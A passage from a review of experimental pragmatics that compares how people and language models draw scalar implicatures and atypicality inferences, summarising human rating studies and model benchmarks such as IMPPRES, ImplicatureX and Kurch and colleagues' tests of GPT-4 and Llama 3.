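Atypicality inferences should more clearly require effort, because the hearer has to work out from the context why the speaker bothered to speak. Ryzhova (2026) argues in *Factors that affect derivation of atypicality inferences in humans* that all the main accounts, including Levinson's, predict that these inferences take effort. Ryzhova ran three experiments in which participants did a second task while they followed the stories. One group tracked a target on a screen, and the others kept words in memory. The second task made participants less accurate on comprehension questions, so it did demand effort, but it did not reliably reduce the inference.

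### Different words and different uses

Results for "some" do not carry over to other scales. In *Scalar Diversity*, van Tiel and colleagues (2016) tested 43 pairs of weaker and stronger words. Participants read a remark such as "She is intelligent" and said whether they would conclude that, according to the speaker, she is not brilliant. Depending on the pair, between 4% and 100% of participants drew the inference, with "some" and "all" near the top and "tired" and "exhausted" near the bottom. People drew the inference more often when the two words were further apart in meaning, and when the stronger word marked the end of its scale, as "all" does and "brilliant" does not. A language model that inferred "not exhausted" from "tired" as readily as "not all" from "some" would apply the textbook rule more consistently than people do.

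Even "some" is less uniform in ordinary speech than in experiments. Degen (2015), in *Investigating the Distribution of Some (but Not All) Implicatures*, collected more than 1,300 uses of the word from recorded telephone conversations. Participants rated how similar in meaning each sentence was to a version with "some, but not all". The ratings varied widely, and many uses carried little or no suggestion of "not all". The suggestion was stronger in phrases like "some of the", which is why Kissine and De Brabanter kept that phrase out of their sentences.

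Degen's results show that the association between "some" and "not all" is only a rough guide to how people use "some". A model that simply learned this association and applied it everywhere would make mistakes in ordinary conversation, as well as in special cases such as Laura's unopened letters, where people take account of what the speaker knows.

### Mentioning the obvious

Kravtchenko and Demberg paired each version of the shopping story, the ordinary one and the one in which John is typically broke, with either the redundant remark "He paid the cashier!" or the informative remark "He got some apples!" Their other 23 stories followed the same design. Participants rated how often John usually pays and how often he usually gets apples on a slider from "Never" (0) to "Always" (100). Each participant read six stories, two of which stopped before the remark as a control to measure prior beliefs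 alone.

Kravtchenko and Demberg ran the experiment three times, with 700 people each time, and changed only the wording of the remark. The table gives the average ratings across the stories in which the person's habits were ordinary.

| Wording | Usually pays: without remark | Usually pays: with remark | Usually gets apples: without remark | Usually gets apples: with remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
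| Exclamation mark | 85.79 | 72.37 | 40.80 | 42.47 |
| "Oh yeah, and ..." | 84.71 | 73.84 | 40.30 | 43.22 |
| Full stop | 85.59 | 80.30 | 41.08 | 46.46 |

The remark about paying lowered the estimate by about 13 points with an exclamation mark, 11 with "Oh yeah, and", and 5 with a full stop. The two emphatic versions did not differ reliably, but the plain version had a clearly smaller effect. That effect may also be less dependable, since another, larger study found the inference only after an emphatic lead-in.

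The control results fit the theory. When John was typically broke, "He paid the cashier!" barely changed the estimate, from 48 to 45.71, so the words alone do not lead people to infer that an event is unusual. The remark about apples did not lower estimates either. With "Oh yeah, and" or a full stop, it raised them slightly but reliably, which is a typicality inference. The rise was smallest with the exclamation mark. Emphasis may therefore make an event seem slightly unusual even when the remark is informative, but this effect is too weak to explain the fall in the ratings for paying.

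In general, the more habitual an event seemed beforehand, the more the remark lowered people's estimates of how habitual it was. Mentioning the least habitual events tended to raise those estimates. Kravtchenko and Demberg found no threshold at which an event becomes predictable enough to trigger the inference.

An average rating of 72 still means that John usually pays, but it doesn't show whether most participants became slightly less sure of this or a minority changed their minds completely. The standard deviation of the ratings rose from about 20 to 29 after the remark, which suggests that people reacted in different ways.

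### How people explain their ratings

In *What inferences do people actually make upon encountering informationally redundant utterances?*, Ryzhova, Mayn and Demberg asked participants to explain each rating. The full results are in Ryzhova's dissertation. The 193 participants each read six stories with a redundant remark, spread over two sessions at least two weeks apart. The average rating was again about 13 points lower with the remark than without it. Two people who could not see the ratings then classified the 1,158 explanations.

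| What the explanation showed | Number | Share | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event is not always usual for this person | 528 | 45.6% | 51.84 |
| The event is usual | 457 | 39.46% | 93.82 |
| The participant considered the inference and rejected it | 71 | 6.1% | 95.46 |
| Unclear | 102 | 8.8% | not comparable |

The average of about 73 thus combines two groups of answers, one around 52 and the other around 94. Someone looking only at the ratings would miss the 71 rejected inferences. In one illustration, a reader wonders whether Mary sometimes does not eat, but decides that after a day of interviews she would be too tired to go out just for a drink. This reader has noticed the redundancy and reasoned about it, but gives the same high rating as someone who noticed nothing.

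Very few people inferred that Mary usually eats in restaurants from David's remark that she ate there. This reasoning appeared in only 16 explanations, and people attributed the remark to an odd or uncooperative speaker in only 8.

The 45.6% figure probably overstates how often the remark caused the inference. The classifiers counted any explanation that left room for exceptions, and Liu and Demberg give the example of a participant who rated Mary's eating at 82 and added that "one could go for just a drink". Someone who had never seen the remark might say the same. The classification covered only stories that contained the remark, so, unlike the ratings, it has no prior-only control. A stricter count would include only the 375 explanations (32% of the total) that mentioned the remark as a reason, but it would miss people who were influenced by the remark and did not say so.

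### Differences between stories and people

Liu and Demberg report that the share of explanations showing the inference ranged from 15.38% for a story about an exhibition to 71.42% for the story that produced the inference most often. They suggest that some stories yield few inferences because it is hard to think of a reason why the person would skip the event. A language model tested on two or three stories could therefore look far better or worse than people simply because of which stories the experimenter chose.

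The inference varied even more between people than between stories. People who did better on Raven's matrices, a test of completing geometric patterns, drew it more often. Ryzhova found no reliable effect of working memory, reading experience or the ability to recognize other people's emotions. The emotion result is only weak evidence about whether people reason about the speaker, because recognizing an emotion is different from working out what someone believes or intends. Ryzhova mentions ongoing work by Bila that does find an effect with a test of reasoning about beliefs and intentions.

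Ryzhova also tested the same people on scalar implicature and found only weak correlations with the atypicality inference. Both inferences may follow from expectations about informative speech, but a person who draws one is not much more likely to draw the other. A language model that draws the implicature from "some" but not the atypicality inference from "She ate there!" could therefore resemble many people. This would be evidence of mere association only if the model also fails to respond to what the speaker knows, or to other changes that should affect the inference.

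Liu and Demberg tried to explain these differences by simulating a reader in ACT-R, a framework for building computer models of human thought.

1. The reader first tries the literal reading. This leaves the remark redundant, so the program lowers the value that it assigns to that reading.
2. If there is time left, the reader tries the option with the highest current value, with some random variation. The options are the literal reading, an explanation that would make the remark informative, and a failed attempt at an explanation.
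3. If an explanation works, the reader accepts it and draws the atypicality inference. Otherwise the program lowers the value of the failed option, and the reader tries again.
4. If time runs out first, the reader draws no inference.

The time limit represents persistence, and Liu and Demberg based each participant's limit on that person's Raven's matrices score. They based the starting value of the literal reading on Kravtchenko and Demberg's ratings of how usual each event is, and the starting value of each explanation on its surprisal under GPT-J, an older language model.

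With these settings, the simulation correctly predicted whether a participant drew the inference in 57.31% of the 1,056 clear cases, compared with 51.81% for a version that treated all people and stories alike. Most of the gain came from persistence. But participants drew the inference in 56.7% of these cases, counting those where they later rejected it, so always predicting the inference would have been almost as accurate. The simulation gives a plausible reason why better reasoners draw the inference more often, namely that they search longer for an explanation, but it cannot yet predict what a particular person will do.

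### Trivial remarks and their speakers

People also look for a point in remarks that are not redundant. In *Why are you telling me this?*, Rees, Reksnes and Rohde (2026) studied trivial remarks such as "The library walls are blue". Libraries do not normally have blue walls, so the remark is informative, but it is hard to see why anyone would want to know. Across four studies with 777 participants, people were likely to infer something further, for example that the walls used to be a different color.

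The inference was more likely when the speaker knew the place and did not usually talk much. A quiet person who says that the walls are blue probably has a particular reason, while a talkative person may not. We would expect this result if hearers reason about why the speaker said anything at all. It would be hard to explain by an association with the sentence, because both kinds of speaker said the same one.

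These remarks prompted inferences even without an exclamation mark or an introductory phrase, whereas Kravtchenko and Demberg's redundant remarks had a much weaker effect without emphasis. Rees and colleagues also found signs that the inferences took effort. There was tentative evidence that participants read a sentence slightly more slowly when they drew an inference from it, and clearer evidence that they slowed down when they had to say whether they accepted the additional meaning.

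A humanlike model should therefore lower its estimates more for some stories than for others, more after an emphatic remark than after a plain one, and hardly at all when the remark is informative. A model that rated every event at 72 after a redundant remark would match the human average almost exactly, but few people answer that way. Because some people draw the inference and others do not, researchers should compare the spread of model and human answers as well as the averages.

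## Judgement experiments on scalar implicature in models

The most direct way to test a language model for scalar implicature is to give it a sentence with "some" and ask what follows from it. The table shows how a model that always reads "some" as "some but not all" would differ from a listener who reasons about the speaker.

| What happens around "Some of the students passed" | Fixed rule | Reasoning about the speaker |
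|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | Not all passed | Probably not all passed |
| The speaker adds "in fact, all of them did" | The speaker has contradicted themselves | The speaker has withdrawn a suggestion |
| Someone had asked "Did any students pass?" | Not all passed | Perhaps not all passed |
| The teacher has marked only half the papers | Not all passed | The teacher doesn't know about the rest |

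Only the last three rows can expose the rule, and early experimenters worked mostly with the first.

### Early tests

Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, tested models trained to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or leaves it open. Their dataset, IMPPRES, has two acceptable answers for the critical pairs. Given "Jo ate some of the cake" and "Jo didn't eat all of the cake", a pragmatic reader should say that the second sentence follows from the first, while a literal reader should say that the first leaves it open.

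Jeretič and colleagues also included plain contradictions, such as "all" with "none", to check that a model understood the words. BERT, an early language model from Google, got these right. On the critical pairs with "some" and "all", its answers fitted the pragmatic reading 55% of the time and the literal reading 36% of the time. BERT treated "or" and "and" as synonyms, and did the same with "good" and "excellent". A model that treats two words as equally strong has no stronger alternative to rule out, so BERT's answers on these pairs can't show whether it draws implicatures.

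BERT probably learned the inference from the ordinary text it was first trained on, rather than from its later training in comparing sentences. Three linguists examined 200 sentence pairs from the data used for that later training. At least two of them agreed on an implicature in only three pairs, and none of those was an inference from "some" to "not all". IMPPRES uses isolated sentences, with no speaker or situation to vary, so it cannot show whether BERT learned a fixed rule or something more flexible.

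Qiu, Duan and Cai (2023) reported in *Does ChatGPT Resemble Humans in Processing Implicatures?* that ChatGPT did not switch between pragmatic and literal readings as flexibly as people do, and that the communicative context did not affect its answers in the usual way. In *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs*, Cho and Kim (2024) studied BERT and GPT-2, which are too old to answer questions reliably, so they compared the models' internal representations of sentences instead. In BERT, 170 of 198 sentences with "some" were closer to a version with "not all" than to one with "possibly all". In GPT-2, 145 were. However, the "possibly all" versions can be odd, as in "Possibly all information should be secret", which may account for part of the difference in closeness.

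Cho and Kim then put a question before each sentence. "Should all information be secret?" makes "not all" relevant to the answer "Some information should be secret", whereas "Should any information be secret?" does not. The choice of question made no difference to BERT. GPT-2's median surprisal for the answer was slightly higher after the "all" question (6.33) than after the "any" question (6.09). Cho and Kim compare this to the extra effort people make when they draw the implicature. But "some" may just be a more common reply to a question with "any".

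Tsvilodub, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Pragmatics with Machines*, asked whether models treat all such inferences alike. They described three open boxes of colored balls and a closed "mystery box" with the same contents as one of them. The model judged a character's remark about the boxes "good" or "bad". If all three open boxes contain a yellow ball and none contains a blue one, "The mystery box contains a blue ball or a yellow ball" is true but misleading, because it suggests that the box might contain a blue ball. "It is possible that the mystery box contains a yellow ball" is also true but too weak, since the box certainly contains one.

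People reject misleading remarks with "or" more readily than weak remarks with "possible". Two of the models, Llama-2-70b and Mixtral-Instruct, showed the same difference, so they were not applying one rule to every weak expression. This evidence is limited, because the models' accuracy on straightforward control items ranged from 53% to 94%, and no model matched people consistently across the experiments. Like Kissine and De Brabanter's participants, a model may also reject a remark because it sounds wrong, without drawing the inference.

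### ImplicatureX

A more recent study, *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026), tests implicatures from real conversations and newspapers. Its dataset, ImplicatureX, has 271 items, each with a short text, a belief that the text implies, and a follow-up that withdraws the belief.

- 46 items are uses of "some" from the telephone conversations that Degen studied. In one of them, a speaker complains that some places "really nail them for tax". The implied belief is that some, but not all, places do so, and the follow-up is "i think they all do that now".
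- 31 items come from *Wall Street Journal* articles, in which readers have to infer how one sentence bears on another.
- 144 items are two-line exchanges from earlier test collections. For example, a speaker who asks "Do you need help with anything?" hears that someone else was looking for help, which implies that the speaker could help that person. The follow-up is "Though they must be done by now."
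- 50 items are other implicatures from telephone conversations.

Two linguists judged a shared batch of items and agreed 85% of the time on whether an implicature was plausible. One of them then checked the rest. The researchers replaced or dropped the items that failed.

The models read the text and a proposed interpretation, and answered whether the interpretation was true or false. A model was counted as recognizing an implicature if it gave "true" a higher probability than "false", averaged over both orders of the options. For OpenAI's GPT models, Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues estimated the probability from ten answers. They tested the newest model, GPT-5.4 from March 2026, with and without its reasoning function ("Thinking").

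The table gives the share of implicatures that each model recognized. The second figure in each cell is from a prior-only control, in which the models saw the proposed belief without the text.

| | "Some" | News articles | Two-line exchanges | Telephone conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.00 / 0.96 | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.67 / 0.95 | 0.46 / 0.56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 / 1.00 | 0.94 / 0.71 | 0.77 / 0.88 | 0.60 / 0.64 |
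| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.87 / 0.68 | 0.69 / 0.83 | 0.44 / 0.46 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.67 / 0.93 | 0.87 / 0.32 | 0.74 / 0.34 | 0.46 / 0.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 / 0.93 | 0.90 / 0.39 | 0.76 / 0.50 | 0.44 / 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.83 / 0.96 | 0.84 / 0.45 | 0.81 / 0.44 | 0.44 / 0.20 |
| People | 1.00 / – | 0.90 / – | 0.91 / – | 0.78 / – |

Gemma 3 27B matches the human score of 1.00 on "some", but the two scores measure slightly different things. A model had to favor "true" outright to be counted as recognizing an implicature. The 90 human participants instead rated how likely each belief was, on a seven-point scale from "absolutely impossible" to "absolutely certain", and Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues counted an implicature as recognized if the rating was above the participant's own average. Half of the items each participant saw included the follow-up withdrawing the belief,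 which lowered that average. Someone who rated every ordinary item 4, the midpoint of the scale, and every withdrawn one 2 would therefore have been counted as recognizing every implicature.

Unlike the models, the participants also practised on six examples before starting. They had to try again if they rated an implied belief as unlikely or a withdrawn one as likely. The human scores therefore come from people who had just learned what the researchers expected.

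### What the models answered without the text

Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B scored perfectly on "some" in a control that didn't show them the utterance. They only had to say whether a statement such as "Some, but not all, places nail them for tax" was true. Such statements usually are, because few things are true of every place or of none, so a model could do well by guessing "true". Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues suggest that the control may reveal how far models have memorized "not all" as the meaning of "some", but the models had no utterance to interpret.

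The perfect scores therefore do not show whether the models draw the implicature, because a model that applies a fixed rule or relies on general knowledge would also get these items right. Showing that the models cannot draw the implicature would need different items.

People might also have scored close to 1.00 without the text, but Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues did not run this control on them. The human scores printed beside the models' control results are the same as those from the main test, so they are not evidence that people rely less than the models on prior beliefs.

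General knowledge cannot explain all of the control results. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, accepted all 144 beliefs from the two-line exchanges. A belief like "You can help by doing X for C" is neither likely nor unlikely until one knows who is talking, so the model probably just tended to answer "true". This tendency would also have raised its score in the main test, where "true" was the correct answer to every recognition item. Including an equal number of interpretations that do not follow from the text would have revealed the bias.

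The control is more useful for the other kinds of implicature. GPT-5.4 accepted 39% of the beliefs from news articles when it wasn't shown the text and 90% when it was. Its score also rose for the two-line exchanges and telephone conversations, so it was using what it read, though it still scored well below people on the telephone conversations.

With "some", by contrast, the GPT models' scores fell when the utterance was added. GPT-5.2 Thinking accepted 43 of the 46 "some, but not all" beliefs without the utterance, but only 31 with it. One possible reason is that the models judged whether a statement was true in the control, but whether it was the right interpretation of someone's words in the main test. A strict reader could believe that not all places charge the tax and still deny that the speaker said so. Such a strict reading would fit with *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), which connects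 longer reasoning with literal readings of "some" and "or". The lower acceptance is also not clearly a failure, since Degen found that many conversational uses of "some" only weakly suggest "not all".

A fairer test would use situations where people expect "all" to be true, such as Laura's letters, which almost always contain checks. It would also measure how much the utterance changes the probability a model gives to "not all", not just whether that probability ends up above one half. If the probability rose from 10% before the utterance to 70% after it, general knowledge could not explain the change.

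### Withdrawing and supporting an implicature

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues then added the follow-ups. A model counted as recognizing a cancellation if the follow-up lowered the probability it gave to the implied belief. With "some", Qwen 3 32B recognized the cancellation in 98% of items, GPT-5.4 Thinking in 93% and Gemma 3 27B in 72%, compared with 100% for people. With the telephone conversations, the best model reached 88%, close to the 92% for people, but GPT-5.4 reached only 38%.

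These scores are hard to compare because any drop counts, however small. The smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, recognized no implicatures in the main test, yet it passed the cancellation test on 74% of the news articles. The test was harder for the GPT models to pass because ten answers can show only large changes. If a GPT model had answered "false" ten times out of ten, its probability could not fall further and it failed automatically.

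This may also be why GPT-5.4 had trouble when another version of the test made the withdrawal explicit, with follow-ups such as "I don't mean to imply that ...". It still passed only half of the telephone items, but it had rejected more than half of the implied beliefs in the first place. Gemma 3 27B improved much more with "some", from 72% to 98%. Evidently it could revise its answer when the follow-up denied "not all" directly, but had sometimes misunderstood less direct follow-ups.

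A stricter score requires both recognizing the implicature and lowering its probability afterwards. People did this for 72% of the telephone items, and GPT-5.4 did so for 28%. On the "some" items, GPT-5.4 did so for 83%.

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also tested follow-ups that supported the belief and irrelevant ones. On the telephone items, GPT-5.4 Thinking kept its answer after 96% of the irrelevant follow-ups but raised its probability after only 32% of the supporting ones. The researchers conclude that models are better at maintaining beliefs than at changing them.

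The scores don't fully support that conclusion. A model can keep its answers the same by ignoring what it reads. Qwen 3 0.6B, which had rejected every implicature, got a perfect score this way. A model that is already certain also can't become more certain. GPT-5.4 had accepted most of the beliefs from the news articles, and its measured probability did not rise after any of the 31 supporting follow-ups.

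The irrelevant follow-ups for "some" are also a problem because the researchers drew them at random from the cancellations of other "some" items, and a sentence like "i think they all do that now" could cancel "not all" in many conversations. Qwen 2.5 32B switched between "true" and "false" on 41% of these items. It may have reacted to the word "all" regardless of the topic, or reasonably taken the sentence as a cancellation.

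Cancellation could in principle reveal a fixed rule, because someone who thinks "some" means "some but not all" should hear "some, in fact all" as a contradiction. But ImplicatureX records only the drop in confidence in "not all", which would occur whether the listener heard a contradiction or a correction. To distinguish the two, researchers would also have to ask whether the speaker's two statements are consistent.

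### Changing the question

A preceding question can make the stronger alternative relevant without changing the wording of the answer. *Expectations in implicatures* (Ginige Batlle and Rohde, 2026) varied the question in this way to compare ChatGPT 5.2 with 35 people. In one item, Jeanne asks either "Toby's house is tiny, right?" or "Have you been to Toby's house?", and Manu replies, "It's small." Participants judged whether Manu could be conveying that the house is tiny. When Jeanne has just said "tiny", Manu's choice of "small" is more noticeable, so a listener has more reason to conclude that the house is not tiny.

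Ginige Batlle and Rohde compared such items with manner implicatures, which arise from odd phrasing. In one example, Ethan says John looks as if someone went to his head with "electric-powered cutting implements". Listeners may infer that the haircut is bad, especially if someone has just asked whether it is good.

Both people and ChatGPT drew more implicatures when the question had brought up the relevant alternative. The question affected the two kinds of implicature about equally for people, but for ChatGPT it affected those from odd phrasing much more than those from words like "small". Ginige Batlle and Rohde take this as a sign that the model relies on surface cues. A model with a partly fixed rule for scalar words would behave this way, although a completely fixed rule would have produced no change.

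Two features of the scalar items complicate the result. "It's small" can be a mild way of agreeing that a house is tiny. The final question also contains "tiny" whichever question Jeanne asked, so it introduces the alternative even when she did not. Separately, the 59 runs of ChatGPT are repeated samples from one model, so they cannot show whether other models would behave similarly.

*Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs* (Kang, 2026) tests a wider range of implicatures, from sarcasm to double negation. On the items with "some", the 20 human participants, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-flash-1.5 all chose the implied meaning every time. The models had more difficulty with remarks such as "Carolyn had the ability to paint the board", which may suggest that she did not paint it. The perfect scores on "some" are weak evidence, because the instructions explained that speakers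 convey hidden meanings and expect listeners to infer them, and the models had only two interpretations to choose from.

Kang also included items in which the speaker said "all". For two older models, GPT-Neo and RoBERTa, Kang counted the interpretation with the lower surprisal as the model's choice. Both chose correctly on all three items with "some" but on only one of the three with "all", so they apparently favored "not all" whatever the speaker had said. Three "all" items are very few, but without them the two models would have looked as good as people on this implicature.

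The way a model has to answer can affect its score as much as the test material does. Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested small models from the Flan-T5 and Qwen2 families on 60 pairs of weaker and stronger words. In one version, the models judged separately whether they could conclude "The movie is not excellent" from "The movie is good", and whether they could conclude "The movie is excellent". In the other, they chose between the two conclusions. Scores were much higher in the second version, where some Qwen2 models came close to 100%.

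This kind of choice has no option for the literal reading. Someone who takes "good" literally would accept neither conclusion, but would probably still pick "not excellent" as the safer option. In Cho's examples, "not excellent" is also always option 1, so a model that tends to answer "1" would do well. IMPPRES handled the literal reading better because it let a model answer that the question was open.

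### Changing what the speaker knows

The clearest contrast in the opening table concerns the speaker's knowledge. This knowledge did not affect GPT-3's answers in Trott's test with Laura's letters. But that test also included a prior-only question, which left out Laura's remark, and GPT-3 answered that all three letters contained checks. Its answer fell to two once she had said "some". Unlike with ImplicatureX, general knowledge cannot explain this result, because it favoured three.

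Trott also asked GPT-3 whether Laura knew the exact total after she had said that all, some or none of the letters contained checks. It answered "yes" in only two of the nine combinations, both when she had said "all". In one of these, she had looked at only two of the three letters. GPT-3 seems to have judged her knowledge mainly from her choice of word. However, it did not treat "none" as a sign of knowledge even when she had opened every letter, although someone who says "none" also sounds sure.

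In *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024) found a similar weakness across a wider set of tasks. The models made systematic errors, especially when they had to consider someone's mental state to interpret language. In a later experiment with images and text, *Can Vision-Language Models Infer Speaker's Ignorance?*, Cho and Maeng (2025) found that Claude combined visual and linguistic cues in a more humanlike way, while GPT and Gemini treated each cue separately and preferred precise, literal interpretations. This preference is the opposite of the fixed rule, but it can also lead a model to overlook what a speaker's choice of words suggests about their knowledge.

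Researchers could test whether a current model uses a fixed rule by giving it many stories like Goodman and Stuhlmüller's and asking for the probability of each possible number of checks, with and without the remark. If the model uses a fixed rule, the remark would lower the probability of three checks as much when Laura had opened one letter as when she had opened all three.

Researchers can also use politeness to vary the grounds for the inference. A guest who tells a host that some people disliked the dinner may be softening the news that everyone did, so the host has less reason to infer "not all". *When Do LLMs Say “Some”?* (2026) applies this idea to DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, comparing situations where the full truth would embarrass someone with neutral ones. A model with the fixed rule would interpret "some" the same way in both.

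## Rating experiments on atypicality inferences in models

A stored link between "some" and "not all" doesn't help a model interpret the remark that Mary ate at a restaurant. In 2024, Kurch and colleagues tested language models on such remarks, using 24 stories that Kravtchenko and Demberg had written for people. In 2026, Chi and colleagues tested newer models on hundreds of short dialogues and collected new human judgements. Some of the models tested in 2026 drew the atypicality inference, while none of those tested in 2024 did. But the experiments also differed in their stories, the wording of the remark and how the models had to answer.

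### Ratings on the original stories

Kurch and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Meta's small Llama 3 8B. Each model read a story, rated how often the character usually does something, from 0% to 100% of the time, and then explained the rating in at most two sentences. For the prior-only control, the story stopped before the remark. As in the human experiment, some stories gave the character unusual habits, and in others the remark was about an incidental event. In the restaurant story, David tells Sally either that Mary ate there or that Mary got to see the kitchen.

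The table gives the average ratings without the remark and then with it. The human figures are from Kravtchenko and Demberg's version with exclamation marks, which is the version the models read.

| | Habitual event, ordinary person | Habitual event, person with unusual habits | Incidental event, ordinary person |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85.79 → 72.37 | 48 → 45.71 | 40.80 → 42.47 |
| GPT-3.5 | 94.40 → 97.04 | 52.71 → 50.20 | 21.19 → 27.25 |
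| GPT-4 | no significant change | 35.89 → 41.46 | 33.96 → 44.39 |
| Llama 3 8B | 87.8 → 94.5 | 16.2 → 31.9 | 36.2 → 23.3 |

None of the models significantly lowered its ratings after "She ate there!" and similar remarks about ordinary people. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 raised theirs slightly, though not reliably. The models had the necessary script knowledge, since they gave high ratings before the remark and much lower ones when the story described unusual habits. Llama 3's results are hard to interpret because its rating nearly doubled when a person with unusual habits did the usual thing, but fell when an ordinary person did something incidental.

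The explanations were consistent with the ratings. In about 49% of GPT-3.5's explanations and 42% of GPT-4's, the remark was taken as confirming the habit. One explanation was that David's statement suggests Mary usually eats when she goes to a restaurant after her interviews. Kurch and colleagues had to add a category for this reasoning because the scheme used for people's explanations had none. Between 4% and 8% of each model's explanations mentioned that the event might be unusual for the person, compared with 45.6% of people's. Even when a model's explanation mentioned this, its rating stayed high.

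The models' starting ratings were so high that they had little room to rise, which complicates the comparison with people. The models may have become more confident in the habit than the change in ratings shows. When Kurch and colleagues used a seven-point scale instead, the rise was statistically significant for GPT-4 (6.58 to 6.75) and Llama 3 (5.62 to 6.32).

A high starting rating can also make a fall smaller, even for a listener who reasons about the speaker. In the earlier calculation, an overhearer who saw a 15% chance that Mary eats on only half her visits lowered their estimate from 88% to 73% when the remark's cost was set to 1. If the overhearer saw only a 1% chance of this, the estimate would fall from about 95% to 93%. A two-point fall would be hard to detect with 24 stories. However, Llama 3's rating started at 87.8, close to the human 85.79, and still rose.

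The instructions may also have affected the ratings. The models tended to refuse to answer for lack of information, so Kurch and colleagues told them to speculate if necessary from "common knowledge of human behavior". A model that followed this instruction might reasonably have based its ratings on what people generally do in restaurants. The models also had to give each rating before explaining it, so they could not work through the story in writing first.

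### Adding two examples

Models often do better when the prompt contains examples of the task. Kurch and colleagues therefore added two stories with sample answers. Each answer gave a low rating after a redundant remark and explained that the event was probably unusual for that person. They ran this test with two different pairs of stories and combined the results.

In a variation, one of the two examples contained a redundant remark and the other an incidental one. A model that understood the task should still have lowered its rating only after redundant remarks.

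| | No remark | Redundant remark | Incidental remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, both examples redundant | 96.2 | 84.1 | 95.0 |
| GPT-4, one example of each kind | 96.2 | 91.9 | 94.8 |
| GPT-3.5, both examples redundant | 96.5 | 89.4 | 84.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, both examples redundant | 85.0 | 81.2 | 73.1 |

Given two redundant examples, GPT-4 lowered its rating by 12 points after a redundant remark, almost as much as people did, and barely changed it after an incidental one. In two-thirds of its explanations, GPT-4 mentioned that the event might be unusual, and in another 18% it considered this possibility but rejected it. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 gave even lower ratings after incidental remarks than after redundant ones. Hearing that Mary saw the kitchen is no reason to think that she seldom eats, so these two models had probably learned only that the examples contained low ratings.

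With one example of each kind, GPT-4's ratings after the two kinds of remark no longer differed significantly. Kurch and colleagues took this as evidence that GPT-4 had matched a template instead of learning to recognize redundancy. But the change also left the model with only one demonstration of the inference, so a smaller effect is not surprising. GPT-4's ratings were still about three points lower after redundant remarks, and 24 stories may be too few to establish a difference of that size.

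Kurch and colleagues also gave GPT-4 incoherent examples, which paired a rating of 100% with an explanation that the event was unusual. GPT-4 copied this combination most of the time when the explanation simply stated that the event was unusual, but less than half the time when the explanation mentioned the usual habit and stated that the remark implied a departure from it. In many of the other cases, GPT-4 wrote that the remark had a different purpose and did not imply anything unusual.

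When the examples instead paired a low rating with an explanation that the event was normal, all three models copied the explanation but gave a high rating to match it, so they were not copying the examples indiscriminately. GPT-4's explicit rejection of the inference supports Kurch and colleagues' conclusion better than its copying does, because it suggests that the model did not treat the redundancy as needing explanation.

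Even if GPT-4 had succeeded completely when given examples, that would have shown only that it could learn the inference from a demonstration. People drew the inference from the same stories without seeing sample answers.

### Breaking the inference into steps

Kurch and colleagues next tested their four steps of the inference separately, from noticing the redundancy to finding a circumstance that would explain it. The table shows in how many of the 24 stories each model gave the kind of answer they were looking for.

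| What the question told the model | What counted as success | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about a redundancy | Finding the redundancy | Did not find it | 18 | 14 |
| The speech contains a redundancy | Finding the redundancy | 13 | 24 | 13 |
| Eating is usual, so the remark must be new or relevant | Suggesting that the event is unusual for the person | 11 | 20 | 2 |
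| Mary probably doesn't usually eat | Saying what she does instead | 14, including 7 vague answers | 13 | 21, plus 2 vague answers |

The table has no row for the norm against redundancy because the answers depended heavily on the question's wording. GPT-3.5 answered no for all 24 stories when asked whether redundant information was "a good and efficient way of communication", but when asked whether it saw any issue with the redundancy, it usually answered no as well. GPT-4 tended to answer that redundancy could be a problem but might serve for emphasis or clarification. Llama 3 more often answered that it was unacceptable.

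Kurch and colleagues conclude that the models had the necessary knowledge but did not apply the norm. They acknowledge that an answer to a direct question doesn't show what a model does unprompted, and that people might also find the norm hard to put into words. The later questions were also leading. The one on which GPT-4 scored 20 out of 24 already stated that the remark was redundant and that there must be a reason for it. Many of GPT-4's answers mentioned only that the person might sometimes forget.

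Llama 3's answers suggest a different explanation for the failure. It may have been able to apply the norm against redundancy without connecting a breach of that norm to Mary's habits. It usually recognized redundancy as a fault, and could easily think of something else for Mary to do. But when asked why the remark might be relevant, it gave specific and sensible reasons for 22 stories, and only two of these involved the event being unusual for the person. When asked more generally why the speaker had made such a remark, it mostly gave reasons to do with the conversation.

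In *What inferences do people actually make upon encountering informationally redundant utterances?*, people revised their beliefs about the person in the story far more often than they gave a conversational explanation. A conversational explanation would also be reasonable, since people do repeat the obvious for emphasis or to be friendly.

If newer models fail to draw atypicality inferences, it is unlikely to be because they cannot explain why an event might be unusual. Liu and Demberg asked GPT-5.2 for five explanations of why the event in each of the 24 stories might be unusual for the person. For every story, at least two of the five matched explanations that people had given. But the question presupposed that the event was unusual, so the result does not show that GPT-5.2 would draw the inference itself.

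### A larger set of events

Twenty-four stories is a small set, and a recent model may have seen them during training. Chi and colleagues built EventTyp, a collection of 2,354 everyday situations, each with a typical and a less typical event that might follow. For "Anahita thanks her boss", the typical event is that she means it, and the less typical one is that she is in tears.

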